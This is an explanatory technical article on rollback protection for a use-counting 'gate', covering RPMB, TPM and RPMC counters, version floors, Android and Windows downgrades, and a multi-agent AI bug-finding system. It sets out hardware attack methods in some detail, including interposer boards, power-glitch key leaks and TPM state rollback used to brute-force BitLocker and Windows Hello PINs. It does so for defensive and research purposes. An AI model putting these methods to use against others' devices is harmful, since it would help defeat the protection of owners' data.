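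An RPMB can hold the gate's records, whereas a TPM counter only lets the gate detect that they are old. OP-TEE's *Secure storage*, the documentation for an open-source TEE for Arm processors, explains that the eMMC standard guarantees that a write to a single block either finishes completely or has no effect. OP-TEE encrypts its RPMB data in blocks of 256 bytes. One block has room for the use count, a 32-byte log head, and one bit each for more than 1,700 approvals. If the gate keeps all its records in that block, it no longer has to update a counter and a disk separately, so a crash can't leave one updated and the other not.

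Larger records can stay in ordinary files. OP-TEE can store a hash of its whole file system in the RPMB, which lets it detect when someone has restored older files. By default, its "secure storage" uses only the ordinary file system and has no rollback protection without an RPMB, which a developer might not expect from the name.

OP-TEE has no eMMC driver, so the ordinary operating system passes OP-TEE's messages to the storage chip. A hostile operating system can block these messages and halt the gate, but it can't forge a write without the key.

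The design relies on keeping that key secret. The write counter can only go up, but the data in the block can take any value, so anyone with the key could write a use count of 3 over a count of 10. A TEE therefore usually controls the key. However, *Keyless Entry* describes a physical attack that overwrote the block on an eMMC chip without the key.

The manufacturer or operator can set the key only once. *Exploiting RPMB authentication* (2024) reports that phone makers do this in a secure environment at the factory. OP-TEE can also set the key automatically, but it sends the key unencrypted through the ordinary operating system, so its documentation restricts this option to testing. OP-TEE normally derives the key from a secret built into the processor. Some chip makers don't publish how to read that secret, and on those platforms OP-TEE uses a constant instead unless the developer replaces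 it. An attacker who knows the constant might be able to calculate the key.

Hartono and colleagues list a read time of about 4 ms for an RPMB and a write time of about 20 ms, or 50 writes a second. At that rate, the write counter would reach its limit of about 4.3 billion after 2.7 years. At one write a second, it would last 136 years. The flash memory could wear out before the counter reaches its limit.

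### Security modules and secure elements

A hardware security module can keep a counter in the same device as the gate's signing key. Burke and colleagues cite the monotonic counter objects in Thales's ProtectServer as an example. Such a counter protects the gate from the host machine's administrators, unless they also administer the module. The operator should ask the maker how fast the counter is and how many increments it can survive. They should also ask whether the module's backups include the counter, because restoring an old backup could then lower it.

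A phone must limit passcode guesses even if a thief controls the phone's main software. Some phones do this with a secure element, a small chip designed to resist tampering.

Apple's *The Secure Enclave* describes one such chip, the Secure Storage Component. It communicates with the Secure Enclave, a protected part of the main processor, over an encrypted and authenticated connection. In Apple devices first released in autumn 2020 or later, the chip contains "counter lockboxes". Each lockbox stores a value for checking the passcode, an 8-bit count of attempts, and an 8-bit limit. For each guess:

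1. The Secure Enclave sends a value derived from the passcode and from a secret unique to the device.
2. The storage chip raises the count before it checks this value.
3. If the count is now above the limit, the chip erases the lockbox. The phone can then never decrypt the data that the passcode protected.
4. Otherwise, the chip checks the value. If it is correct, the chip returns the secret needed to decrypt the data and resets the count to zero.

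A thief who cuts the power after step 2 uses up a guess without getting an answer. The main processor also cannot skip the increment, because the storage chip performs it. This design is closer to Sarmenta and colleagues' count-limited objects than to a TPM policy that checks a counter but relies on software to increment it.

The gate couldn't use a lockbox unchanged, because entering the correct passcode resets the count. It would need a chip that counts successful uses and never resets. As the lockbox shows, a counter that can go down may still be safe, as long as the chip itself controls when it does.

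Older Apple devices used EEPROM, a plain form of rewritable memory, connected only to the Secure Enclave. It had no lockboxes or security features of its own, so its protection against outside access depended on that physical connection.

### The rise and withdrawal of SGX counters

Intel once offered a counter service for SGX enclaves. Cen and Zhang described it in 2017 in *Trusted Time and Monotonic Counters with Intel Software Guard Extensions Platform Services*. SGX itself had no counters, so the service used the management engine, a small computer in the chipset with its own replay-protected storage.

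The engine had little storage, so Intel kept the counters in a database outside it. A service enclave arranged them in a Merkle tree, much like the one Sarmenta and colleagues had proposed, and stored only the root hash in the engine. The enclave made each update itself and sent the new root to the engine.

Each counter had a unique identifier and a rule specifying which enclaves could use it. If the database became corrupted, or the service enclave lost its pairing with the engine, the service deleted every counter and started again. Cen and Zhang therefore told developers to prepare for missing counters. If its counter were missing, the gate would have to halt, as it would after someone cleared a TPM.

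Matetic and colleagues measured the service for their 2017 ROTE paper. Hartono and colleagues report that in those measurements an increment took 80 to 250 ms and a read took 60 to 140 ms. The memory survived about 1.05 million writes, so a program that incremented its counter continuously could wear the memory out in one to three days. Every change to any counter sent a new root to the same engine, so one busy program could also shorten the life of the service for all the others.

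Other measurements were somewhat faster. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* reports an average of 60 ms per increment on Windows. *Trust Management as a Service* (2020) gives a limit of 20 increments a second.

*Trust Management as a Service* also shows how to use such a slow counter sparingly. Its system, PALÆMON, starts only if the number in its database matches the counter. It then increments the counter, leaving the database one behind while the service runs. A clean shutdown updates the database's number to match. If someone restores an older database, the numbers differ and PALÆMON exits. This scheme needs only one increment per run, but a crash also leaves the numbers different, so PALÆMON can't distinguish a crash from an attack.

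Intel later removed the counters from its Linux development kit, starting with version 2.9, according to its support article *Unable to find Alternatives to Monotonic Counter Application Programming Interfaces (APIs)*, last reviewed in August 2021. The same article says that Windows 10 still supports them. A second Intel support article says that enclaves on server hardware cannot use the service.

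Intel's customer support told a developer, Jangid__Mohit_Kumar, in a forum exchange that Intel dropped the service because most SGX customers used servers, which generally lacked the management engine. The support agent agreed that this was a market decision, not a response to a security flaw. The agent also said that Intel no longer supported the service on any platform, which contradicts the articles about Windows 10. Either way, a gate on a server or a Linux machine can't rely on it.

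Intel notes that some cloud providers now use TPMs for counters, but the same support agent says SGX never had a secure path to a TPM. The enclave's requests have to pass through untrusted software, so the gate must again set up an authenticated session with the TPM.

### Comparing the stores

The table converts the delays reported above into updates per second. The TPM figures combine Hartono and colleagues' comparison with the slower measurements in the previous section.

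| Store | Updates per second | Lifetime updates | Attacker it is designed for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete TPM | 2 to 40, fewer on chips that limit increments | About 100,000 to 1.4 million | Software on the host, including an administrator's |
| Firmware TPM | Depends on the model | Depends on the model and its flash chip | The same, plus someone who rewrites the flash chip if the machine has replay protection |
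| Fuse counter | Depends on the chip | One per fuse | Someone who replaces external memory |
| Rewritable on-chip counter | Depends on the chip | Depends on the memory | Someone who replaces external memory |
| RPMB | About 50 | About 4.3 billion, if the flash lasts | An operating system or person without the key |
| Hardware security module | Depends on the model | Depends on the model | An administrator of the host but not of the module |
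| Apple's counter lockbox | One per passcode attempt | Resets after a correct passcode | A thief who guesses passcodes, even with control of the main software |
| SGX counter service | 4 to 20 | About 1.05 million | The host's operating system and administrator |

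## Can an attacker bring back an older program instead of older data?

A counter lets the gate check that its records are current, but it doesn't control which version of the gate reads them. Suppose version 1 of the gate has a bug that makes it skip the revocation list for some approvals, and version 2 fixes it. An attacker with administrator rights replaces version 2 with version 1. The records still match the counter, so version 1 opens them as usual and then releases the item on a revoked approval. If version 1 has a worse flaw that lets an attacker run their own code inside it, the attacker can also use the gate's signing key to forge records, which the counter can't prevent.

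Like the old records, the old program has a valid signature, because its developer really did release it.

### How a device refuses an old version

The defence begins with signed boot. When the device starts, a small program in unchangeable memory, the boot ROM, checks the signature of the next program before running it. That program checks the one after it, and so on up to the operating system. The operator can extend this chain to the gate. Signed boot stops altered programs, but version 1 of the gate passes every check. To refuse it, the device also needs:

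1. A version number inside the signed part of the program file. If the number were outside, an attacker could relabel version 1 as version 2.
2. A version floor, the lowest number that the device will still start, in fuses or other storage where an attacker can't lower it.
3. A comparison of the two numbers at every start, before the program runs.

Ban's *Rollback protection in TF-M secure boot*, a design note from Arm, recommends a security number that is separate from the ordinary version number and raised only when a release fixes a security flaw. Releases 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2 might all have security number 5, so an operator who has trouble with 2.2 can go back to 2.1. If release 2.3 fixes a security flaw, it gets number 6. Once the device's minimum security number is raised to 6, it refuses the three earlier releases.

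If a device has no hardware counter but keeps its installed program in on-chip memory, the boot loader can compare a new program's number with the installed one's instead of with a separate floor. This is safe only if the installed program can be trusted not to tamper with that memory, so Ban advises using a hardware counter wherever the chip has one.

### When to raise the floor

Suppose the device raises its floor to 6 as soon as it installs release 2.3, and 2.3 then fails to start. The device now refuses every older release. If the floor is stored in fuses, nobody can lower it. The operator needs a new release numbered 6 or higher and a way to install it on a machine that won't start.

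Ban therefore recommends that a device that can return to its previous program should first run the new one on trial, and raise the floor only after the new program passes a health check, which may take a second restart. A device that overwrites its old program can't go back, so it can raise the floor once it has verified the new program's signature.

During the trial, an attacker can still reinstall the old release. If they can make the health check fail or prevent the second restart, they can keep the floor low indefinitely. The gate's operator should therefore treat a security fix as unfinished until the floor has gone up.

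### Caliptra's version floors

Caliptra is an open-source hardware root of trust that chip makers can build into server processors, network cards and drives. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* specification adopts a requirement from NIST, the US standards agency, that an update mechanism be able to block a return to a genuine earlier version that has a security weakness.

CHIPS Alliance's *Security Version Number (SVN) Anti-Rollback Specification* separates a release's own number from the floor that the release requests. A release numbered 10 can request a floor of 7, which leaves versions 7 to 9 available if something goes wrong. But this choice doesn't apply to Caliptra's own firmware or to the signed manifest that covers the chip's main firmware. For these, the device raises the floor to the new release's number during start-up, so once it accepts a higher-numbered release, it rejects lower-numbered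 ones.

Only the boot ROM can burn the fuses, and only when signed firmware requests it. If later firmware could burn them, an attacker who took control of that firmware could set the minimum version above every existing release and leave the device unable to start.

The limited number of fuses is another reason to raise the floor rarely. Caliptra has 128 fuses for its own firmware version, while a sample configuration allows eight steps for each of several other components. At one increase a month, 128 steps would last more than ten years, but eight would last only eight months. Once the steps run out, the device still enforces the highest floor but can't block later releases that turn out to be flawed.

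Another fuse switches off the version checks. CHIPS Alliance intends it for development and manufacturing, and says nobody should set it on a production device. Caliptra also issues a certificate that contains the floor, the firmware's number and a fingerprint of settings, including this fuse. A remote service that holds the gate's keys can use the certificate to refuse a device whose floor is too low or whose checks are off.

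### Sealing keys to a minimum version

Sealing can prevent an old version of the gate from opening the records even if it starts. Sealing them to one exact version would also lock out the next update, so the boot code can derive a chain of keys instead. It calculates a key for the highest version number it will ever support from a secret in the device, then hashes its way down:

*K*ᵥ = H(*K*ᵥ₊₁).

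The boot code gives each version only its own key. Version 2 can hash *K*₂ to get *K*₁ and open the records that version 1 sealed. Version 1 can't reverse the hash to get *K*₂, so it can't open records that version 2 sealed.

However, version 1 can still open old copies sealed under *K*₁. An attacker who kept a copy containing the gate's signing key can restore that copy with version 1 and exploit the flaw to get the key. After a serious fix, the gate therefore needs a new signing key, and auditors must stop accepting the old one for new records.

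A TPM can also prevent an older version of the gate from opening old copies. The operator creates a second counter for the version floor and gives the sealed key a policy that identifies each version of the gate by its measurement. If the counter starts at 500, version 1 can use the key while the counter is at most 500, and version 2 can use it while the counter is at most 501. Raising the counter to 501 prevents version 1 from opening even old copies, unless an attacker has already extracted the key.

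### Old applications on Android phones

Many Android phones support version floors, but most makers in a large study didn't use them. *Spill the TeA* (Busch, Mao and Payer, 2024) examined trusted applications, the small programs that run in a phone's TEE and handle tasks such as PIN checks, fingerprints and payments. Phones usually keep these programs as signed files in ordinary storage. An attacker who controls Android can therefore give the TEE an old file, and only a version floor stops the TEE from loading it.

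Busch and colleagues selected 51 phone models from Samsung, Xiaomi, Oppo, Vivo and Transsion, which together had more than 65% of the Android market. They collected 1,330 firmware images for these phones and extracted 35,541 copies of trusted applications, 293 of them distinct. They worked out the file formats to read each copy's version counter and see when it changed. They also searched security talks, blogs and the makers' bulletins for published flaws, and matched 37 of them to applications in the collection.

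The study found 190 counter increases, all on Samsung phones. The other four makers never raised a counter. BeanPod, one of the TEEs, had no counter in its application format, but others did.

Of the copies, 2,582 had a published flaw, and counter increases blocked flawed versions of only 22 applications. Busch and colleagues counted 265 flawed applications that phones with the latest firmware would still load, although their figures for the individual makers add up to 307. These applications affected 29 of the 51 models. Releasing a fixed version didn't help while the phone still accepted the old one. Withdrawing an application didn't help either, because an attacker could supply the file from earlier firmware. The study covered only published flaws, so the real number may be higher.

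The researchers confirmed the problem on actual phones. A Samsung Galaxy S10 with firmware from January 2023 loaded all seven of the old, flawed applications they had identified, but rejected an eighth whose counter Samsung had raised. On two fully updated phones, one from Samsung and one from Xiaomi, they took control of an old application through its known flaw.

When Samsung did raise a counter to block a flawed version, it took an average of 99 days after the flaw became public, and an average of 245 days on one group of newer phones. Samsung raised the counters regularly on the most recent models in the study, the Galaxy S21 and S22.

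Raising a counter can also reveal a flaw. Samsung raised the counter of a copy-protection application on the Galaxy A10 after fixing a critical flaw, but not on the S10, S20 or A40, which used the same code. An attacker who noticed the increase could look for the flaw and use it on the other three models. Busch and colleagues recommend raising the counter on every affected model before publishing the flaw. Raising counters regularly should also reveal less, since most increases wouldn't point to a particular flaw.

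Google's Pixel 6 and later models avoid the problem by including all trusted applications in the signed firmware image, so nobody can load one separately. The disadvantage is that other companies can't add their own.

Samsung told Busch and colleagues that it couldn't add the protection to the vulnerable models they had reported, because it required extensive internal changes. Xiaomi, Oppo, Vivo and the chip maker MediaTek had not replied by publication. *Not To Be Trusted*, a later talk at the congress of the German hacker association Chaos Computer Club (CCC), still describes missing rollback protection as a widespread problem on Android.

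### The Windows downgrade

In 2024, security researcher Leviev reported flaws that let an administrator return a fully updated Windows machine to older, vulnerable versions of its files, according to SecurityWeek. One of these flaws, *CVE-2024-21302*, affects virtualization-based security (VBS), a Windows feature that uses the hypervisor to keep secrets from the rest of the operating system, including its administrators. According to the US National Vulnerability Database, an attacker could bring back old system files to reintroduce flaws that Microsoft had fixed, get around parts of VBS and read the data it protected.

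Microsoft had too many old files to block them one by one. In August 2024 it released an optional policy that blocks outdated VBS files as a group, and NVD reports that Microsoft completed its fixes on 8 July 2025. Microsoft's *Guidance for blocking rollback of Virtualization-based Security (VBS) related security updates* (2024), which was still current in July 2026, describes three protections:

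| Protection | On by default? | What it prevents | Effect on legitimate rollbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy loaded at each start | Yes | Loading outdated VBS files during that session | The owner can uninstall an update and still start the machine |
| Policy locked into the firmware | No | Removing the policy or replacing it with an older one | The machine won't start after a return to an earlier state without the policy |
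| VBS keys sealed to the policy version | Yes, on Windows 11 version 24H2 and some server versions | Opening protected data after a rollback of both the policy and the files | The owner can go back one update |

The one-update allowance presumably helps an attacker too, since the keys still open after that step back.

The locked policy is the closest of the three to a version floor, and it has the same risks. If someone removes the policy, the machine fails to start, shows no error, and may restart repeatedly. Reformatting the disk doesn't remove the lock. To remove it, the owner has to turn off Secure Boot, the signed-boot feature of PCs, so anyone else who can change that setting can remove the lock too. Microsoft warns administrators to update their recovery media first, because older media might not start the machine.

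Microsoft sets a separate minimum version for the Windows boot manager, the program that starts the operating system. Microsoft's *How to manage the Windows Boot Manager revocations for Secure Boot changes* (2023) explains that the boot manager compares its own version number with one stored in the firmware and stops if its own is lower. Boot managers released before Microsoft added this check can still run. To block those, the administrator must also revoke the 2011 certificate that Microsoft used to sign them.

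Both steps were still optional in late August 2026. Microsoft plans to make the certificate's revocation automatic and has promised at least six months' notice, but it had not yet announced a date. With that notice, automatic revocation can't begin before late February 2027. Until it does, each administrator has to weigh the risk of a downgrade against the risk that a machine won't start. Microsoft lists VMware virtual machines with Secure Boot among the systems that fail to start after these changes, so an operator who runs the gate on one should test the changes on a spare machine first.

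## What have tests of shipped hardware found?

Counters and version floors protect the gate only if the chips that hold them work as specified. Firmware TPMs are hard to protect from rollback because they keep their encrypted state on a separate flash chip. Many recent PCs rely on a counter inside that chip to detect an old copy. In November 2026, Werling and colleagues at the Technical University of Berlin published what they call the first public security analysis of these counters in PCs on the market. They rolled back the TPM state on both AMD and Intel machines and used this to guess PINs that the TPM should have protected.

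### How RPMC works

The counters follow a standard called RPMC, for Replay Protected Monotonic Counter. Intel published the design in 2013, and JEDEC, the standards body for memory chips, adopted it in 2021. An ordinary flash chip accepts commands from anyone who connects to its pins. RPMC assumes an attacker with that access, so it authenticates the counter's messages with keys:

1. In the factory, the processor and the flash chip agree on a secret root key for each counter. The chip accepts this key only once and sets the counter to zero.
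2. At each start, the processor sends the chip a short value called the key data. Both sides compute a session key from this value and the root key.
3. To raise the counter, the processor sends the counter's current value with a MAC made from the session key. The chip checks both, adds one and reports success, but it doesn't sign this report.
4. To read the counter, the processor sends a new random tag. The chip returns the tag and the counter's value, with a MAC over both.

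An attacker on the wires between the two chips can therefore forge the answer to an increment, but not to a read. They can't replay an earlier answer to a read either, because it contains the wrong tag.

The TPM's encrypted state, much like the gate's own records, includes a number that must match the counter. RPMC also protects other start-up settings, such as whether Secure Boot is on.

### Restoring an old copy on nine computers

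Werling and colleagues first tried the simplest attack on nine computers dating from 2015 to 2025. They copied the flash chip's contents, changed the TPM's state, for example by entering a wrong PIN, and shut the computer down. They then wrote the copy back and checked whether the TPM's count of failed attempts had returned to its earlier value.

| Computers | RPMC in use | Old copy detected |
|---|---|---|
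| Two with Intel processors | Yes | Yes |
| Three with Intel processors | No | Yes |
| Two with AMD processors | Yes | Yes |
| Two with AMD processors | No | No |

The seven computers that detected the old copy discarded it and started with an empty TPM. On Windows, the owner then had to enter a recovery key for the encrypted disk and set up a new PIN. In Chu and colleagues' terms, these computers detected the rollback but did not resist it. A gate on such a machine would have to halt, as it would after someone cleared the TPM.

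The three Intel machines without RPMC probably relied on the management engine's timer-based counter. The two AMD desktops, one with a processor from 2019 and one from 2024, seem to have had no equivalent. Attacking them requires only a flash programmer, a common tool for reading and writing flash chips. Werling and colleagues conclude that AMD processors probably have no rollback protection of their own, but note that the machines they tested may not represent all AMD systems.

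The gate's TPM counter is part of the same saved state. An attacker who copied both the disk and the flash chip of such a desktop should therefore be able to restore them together, with the same result as when a host restores a virtual TPM along with its guest. The researchers tested this only with the count of failed attempts, but the method does not depend on which part of the state the attacker wants to reset.

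### AMD's use of the counter

The two AMD machines with RPMC rejected the simple restore, but AMD's firmware doesn't properly check that the counter has increased. When someone enters a wrong PIN, the firmware sends an increment command and accepts the unsigned report of success without following up with a signed read.

An attacker can exploit this with an interposer, a small circuit board between the processor and the flash chip. The board blocks the increment and reports success in the chip's place. Suppose the counter is at 500. The processor saves a new TPM state numbered 501, but the counter stays at 500. The attacker then restores state 500. At the next start, the processor does a signed read of the counter, receives a genuine 500, and accepts the old state.

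The attack needs no keys and works with any maker's RPMC chip. Werling and colleagues carried it out on a 2025 HP laptop. They expect it to work on Microsoft's Pluton security processor too, because they saw the same unconfirmed increments when Pluton ran the TPM.

The fault lies in how AMD uses RPMC, since the standard provides the signed read that would have exposed the missing increment. Intel's firmware performs this read after every increment. A gate that raised its own TPM counter without reading the new value in an authenticated session would have the same flaw.

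### Winbond's chips

The researchers also tested five RPMC flash chips from Winbond, Macronix and GigaDevice by briefly disturbing their power supply. A disturbance at the right moment made Winbond's chips return the session key in response to a status request. The chips appear to use the same internal register for secret calculations and outgoing data, and the disturbance stops them from clearing it in between.

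An attacker who has the session key can sign any counter value. The attacker restores an old TPM state and puts an interposer in front of the flash chip. When the processor reads the counter, the interposer returns the old value that matches the restored state. This attack works even against firmware that confirms every increment.

This is a product fault, because the standard requires increments to withstand power disturbances and Winbond's data sheet repeats that requirement. Both Winbond chips in the test leaked the key, as did one in a commercially available laptop, so Werling and colleagues consider the whole RPMC design at fault. Winbond has more than a quarter of the market for this type of flash memory.

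Intel's use of the standard makes the leak worse. The key data should change at every start so that the session key does too, but Intel's firmware always sends the same value. An attacker who obtains the session key once can therefore use it for as long as the machine keeps that chip. The researchers demonstrated this on a Framework laptop with an Intel processor.

GigaDevice's chip didn't leak its key, but a disturbance could make it sign a counter value lower than the real one. The wrong values varied, and an attacker would need one that matched a particular old state, so the researchers considered the practical danger small. Macronix's chips withstood both attacks.

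### A gap in the standard

RPMC doesn't specify what a chip should do when its counter reaches the maximum, about 4.3 billion. All three makers' counters go back to zero, whereas the write counter of a replay-protected memory block stops.

The researchers got a Winbond counter to return to zero after about four weeks of continuous increments, and the other two makers' chips after about six weeks. Macronix calculated that this would take about 680 years at the minimum interval between updates and closed the report as impractical to exploit. That figure corresponds to one increment every five seconds, but the researchers sent commands as fast as the chips accepted them.

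An attacker gains little from this against a TPM, since they could reuse an old state only once before having to go through all 4.3 billion values again. The consequences would be worse if a manufacturer used an RPMC counter as a version floor, because every old firmware version would become valid again. Werling and colleagues found no product that uses RPMC this way.

### From an old TPM state to a PIN

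The researchers used the rollbacks to attack two kinds of PIN. Windows Hello, the Windows sign-in system, accepts PINs as short as four digits. BitLocker, the Windows disk encryption, can require a separate PIN before the operating system starts, which by default must have at least six digits. The TPM protects both PINs by limiting wrong guesses. According to Microsoft's documentation, it allows 32, then one more every ten minutes.

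At that rate, trying all 10,000 four-digit PINs takes about 69 days, and trying a million six-digit PINs takes about 19 years. Restoring the TPM's state between restarts removes the wait because the TPM no longer has a record of the earlier failures. The attack then runs as fast as the computer can restart and accept guesses. Windows Hello allows five guesses per start, while BitLocker relies entirely on the TPM's limit and allows 32. The researchers reached 4.14 guesses a minute against Hello and 34.1 against BitLocker, so the longest times are

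10,000 / 4.14 ≈ 2,415 minutes ≈ 40 hours for a four-digit Hello PIN, and

1,000,000 / 34.1 ≈ 29,326 minutes ≈ 20 days for a six-digit BitLocker PIN.

The table gives the longest time for each length of PIN.

| Digits | With the ten-minute wait | Hello after rollback | BitLocker after rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 69 days | 40 hours | 5 hours, if an administrator allows such short PINs |
| 6 | 19 years | 168 days | 20 days |
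| 8 | 1,903 years | 46 years | 6 years |

An attacker who tries PINs in random order would need about half as long on average. The researchers calculated these times from measured speeds and did not search a whole range. In each demonstration, they started close to a PIN they knew and reached it after 236 guesses, which took 57 minutes against Hello and just under seven minutes against BitLocker.

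Both laptops in the demonstrations imposed a wait of two hours per guess once Hello was in use. With that setting, an attacker without a rollback would need up to 833 days to guess a four-digit PIN, but a longer wait does not slow an attacker who can erase the count of failed guesses. If the owner's employer uses the Hello PIN for single sign-on, a stolen PIN also gives access to company services.

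A third version of the attack remains untested. Someone who had already copied the encrypted Hello key from the disk could send guesses straight to the TPM from another operating system. This would avoid Windows' limit of five guesses per start and should make guessing about as fast as in the BitLocker attack.

All these attacks require hours or weeks of access to the opened computer, so they mainly threaten lost, stolen or seized machines. The equipment is cheap (the interposer's microcontroller costs about $5), but designing a board that works at the speed of the flash chip's connection took considerable skill.

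### The companies' replies

Werling and colleagues told Winbond in January 2025 that its chips were sensitive to power disturbances, and in April 2026 that the chips leaked the key. They told AMD about the unconfirmed increments in February 2026 and Microsoft about the attack on Windows Hello in April. When the paper came out in November, none of the companies had committed to fixing the underlying faults, but AMD has since announced a fix.

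| Company | Assessment | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| AMD | CVE-2026-43613, severity 5.1 out of 10 | Firmware updates planned for November 2026 to February 2027 |
| Winbond | Still evaluating the key leak | Possibly a new version of the chip, with no date |
| Intel | The fixed key data is a weakness but not a vulnerability | Refers owners to their computer's maker |
| Microsoft | Hello attack of moderate severity, with no CVE number | Will raise the recommended minimum Hello PIN to six digits |
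| Macronix | Confirms that its counter returns to zero, but considers this impractical to exploit | None |
| GigaDevice | Trying to reproduce the wrong counter values | Pending |
| JEDEC | Forwarded the proposal on the counter's maximum to its committee | None so far |

AMD published its bulletin on 17 November, according to unwire.hk's *BitLocker PIN 防護被破 6 位數暴力破解時間 由 19 年縮至 20 天* (2026). The bulletin covers some Ryzen, Ryzen AI, Athlon and EPYC processors. Owners can't get the update directly from AMD, because each computer maker has to build it into new firmware for its own models. Tom's Hardware's *AMD and Winbond vulnerabilities let attackers brute-force BitLocker PINs* says that makers are often slow to do this and dislike updating machines more than a few years old.

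Werling and colleagues warn that the update also needs a version floor. A fix that confirms RPMC increments can't help the two AMD desktops, which have no RPMC counter. The researchers reported that problem to AMD only in November 2026.

Intel said on 16 November that the research "did not demonstrate a vulnerability in an Intel component", as TechRadar's *A 19-year BitLocker PIN crack just became a 20-day job* reports. Intel had at first rejected the report about its fixed key data, then reopened it in September. Werling and colleagues accept Intel's classification, since the fixed value is harmless until a chip leaks its key. But Intel could reduce the damage without waiting for Winbond, either by choosing new key data at every start or by returning to its timer-based counter on machines with Winbond chips. The researchers prefer the second option, which would avoid the flash chip's counter.

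They see no remedy for Winbond's chip except a redesign that never puts a secret into a register outsiders can read. They also want JEDEC to specify what happens when the counter reaches its maximum, and AMD to add protection for machines without RPMC.

TechRadar reports that Microsoft is testing a version of Windows 11 that suggests six digits for a new Hello PIN on personal accounts, although users can still choose four. The researchers recommend adding two digits to both kinds of PIN, and idw's *Windows-Sicherheit* (2026), a press release from the university, also recommends longer PINs. The researchers would also like Windows to permanently block the Hello PIN after 32 failed attempts, because an owner who has forgotten it can reset it through a Microsoft account.

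A longer PIN gives the attacker more combinations to try, but no similar temporary fix protects the gate, because resetting its use count requires no guessing. An operator whose gate depends on an affected firmware TPM therefore needs the firmware fix, a different TPM or a counter outside the TPM.

On some AMD machines, Linux 5.19 and later report whether RPMC is in use, and the update tool fwupd displays the result. A machine without RPMC may accept a simple restore, and one with RPMC needs AMD's update. Werling and colleagues know of no similar report for Intel machines, where someone has to inspect the main board and possibly record the traffic to the flash chip.

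### Earlier attacks on protected storage and TPMs

The replay-protected memory block, which also combines a secret key with a counter, has failed at several levels too. Werling and colleagues cite a 2020 Western Digital paper on weaknesses in the protocol itself, which can affect any product that follows it. *Keyless Entry* (2024) describes an attack that used electromagnetic pulses to disturb an eMMC chip. *Exploiting RPMB authentication*, from the same year, describes an attack on the way a closed-source TEE used the block, which involved removing the storage chip from its board. Software updates can fix a TEE, but a faulty storage chip generally has to be replaced.

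Attacks on discrete TPMs have mostly used the exposed wires between the TPM and the processor. An eavesdropper can record a disk key as the TPM sends it, unless the software encrypts the session. An attacker can also reset the TPM while the computer keeps running, even if the session is encrypted. This clears the registers that hold the measurements of the running software, and the attacker can then enter the measurements of the genuine gate. Neither attack lowers a counter in the TPM's permanent memory. But if the gate's signing key is sealed to its measurements, the reset could give the attacker that key and let them forge records.

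Firmware TPMs don't use those wires, but their security depends on the processor that runs them. Sims's *Researchers fully compromise AMD fTPM, confirming voltage fault injection vulnerability* describes a 2023 attack on AMD's security processor. Researchers from TU Berlin and the Fraunhofer institute SIT manipulated the power supply of Zen 2 and Zen 3 processors and could then extract everything the TPM protected. An attacker with the keys that encrypt the TPM's state might not need an old copy of that state, because they could write a new one with any counter value.

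Some attacks need no physical access. AMD's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Reference Code Errata* lists CVE-2026-6727, a flaw in the sample code the Trusted Computing Group provides to TPM makers. The time a TPM takes to decrypt certain messages reveals something about their contents. An attacker with elevated privileges on the machine can use this to recover the secret that starts an authenticated session, or to falsify the keys that sign the TPM's statements. With the session secret, the attacker could give the gate a false counter value, and with a false signing key they could deceive an outside auditor. AMD rates the flaw's severity at 8.3 out of 10 and has sent corrected firmware to computer makers.

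### Attacks on TEE memory

Kisand and Randmets warned that memory encryption is weak against an attacker with the right hardware, and several attacks since 2024 have exploited this weakness.

BadRAM, published in December 2024, altered the small chip that reports a memory module's size. The processor then used addresses beyond the module's real size, so two different addresses led to the same memory. Through the second address, the host could save a confidential virtual machine's encrypted memory and put it back later. For the gate, this means the host could restore the root hash in memory to its release 3 value, together with the disk. AMD responded with firmware that checks the reported size at start-up.

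Battering RAM, from 2025, gets around that check with an interposer that sits between the processor and its memory and misdirects addresses only after the machine has started. It affects Intel's SGX as well as AMD's SEV-SNP.

TEE.fail, also from 2025, records encrypted data as it travels to newer DDR5 memory. The same contents at the same address always produce the same encrypted data, and the attack used these repetitions to recover attestation keys from Intel processors. Someone with such a key can sign a valid attestation for a program that runs outside any TEE. A key service that relied on attestation would then send the protected item's key to a false gate, regardless of the value in the real gate's counter.

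| Attack | Access needed | Equipment | Guarantee that failed | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 attack on AMD firmware TPMs | Several hours with the computer | About $200 | The TPM's secrets stay inside it | None for a related flaw in Zen 1 and Zen+; the researchers advise a strong passphrase |
| Timing flaw in TPM sample code | Elevated software privileges | None | Only the gate and the TPM know the session secret | Firmware update |
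| BadRAM | Brief access to the memory modules | About $10 | The host can't restore old memory contents | Firmware check at start-up |
| Battering RAM | Access to install an interposer | About $50 | The host can't restore old memory contents | None, since the makers exclude such attacks |
| TEE.fail | Access to install an interposer | Under $1,000 | Attestation keys stay secret | None, since the makers exclude such attacks |

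AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes a physical attack on the security processor that affects SEV-SNP. AMD considers the attack outside its threat model but has released mitigations. An operator whose provider might be hostile can't count on such mitigations, and should assume that a TEE doesn't protect the gate against someone who can open the server.

### Looking for flaws before release

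A flaw in a processor's boot ROM or circuit design can stay in every device for life, so developers have to find it before they manufacture the chip. In *MJOLNIR*, MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues (2026) describe a system that uses AI agents (language models that search code and run tools) to look for such flaws. They applied it to three open-source projects for hardware roots of trust: OpenTitan, OpenPRoT and Caliptra. Caliptra's version floors stop a device from starting old firmware.

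General bug-finding tools often rely on crashes to detect faults, but a root of trust can fail without crashing. Caliptra's firmware once accepted certain commands without checking whether the caller was allowed to issue them. Every instruction ran normally, so only someone who knew which callers the design trusts could recognize the fault. An agent might also report correct code as a fault. OpenTitan deliberately checks some values twice so that a single electrical disturbance can't bypass the check, but the second check can look redundant.

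Mjolnir therefore gives its agents a short description of each project's trust boundaries and defences, and works in stages:

1. One agent surveys the project and answers the other agents' questions about it.
2. Other agents examine the source files and report possible flaws, and another merges duplicates.
3. A reviewing agent tries to refute each report.
4. For each report that survives, an agent writes a test that triggers the flaw in the project's own test system. Mjolnir checks that the agent hasn't changed the code under test, and the reviewer examines the result.

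The projects' maintainers confirmed 64 of the findings as previously unknown security bugs. That count includes places where the code lacked an extra safeguard that the project requires, so not all 64 are working attacks. When Caliptra's maintainers judged findings on one part of its firmware without knowing where they came from, they accepted between 83% and 100%, depending on the language model.

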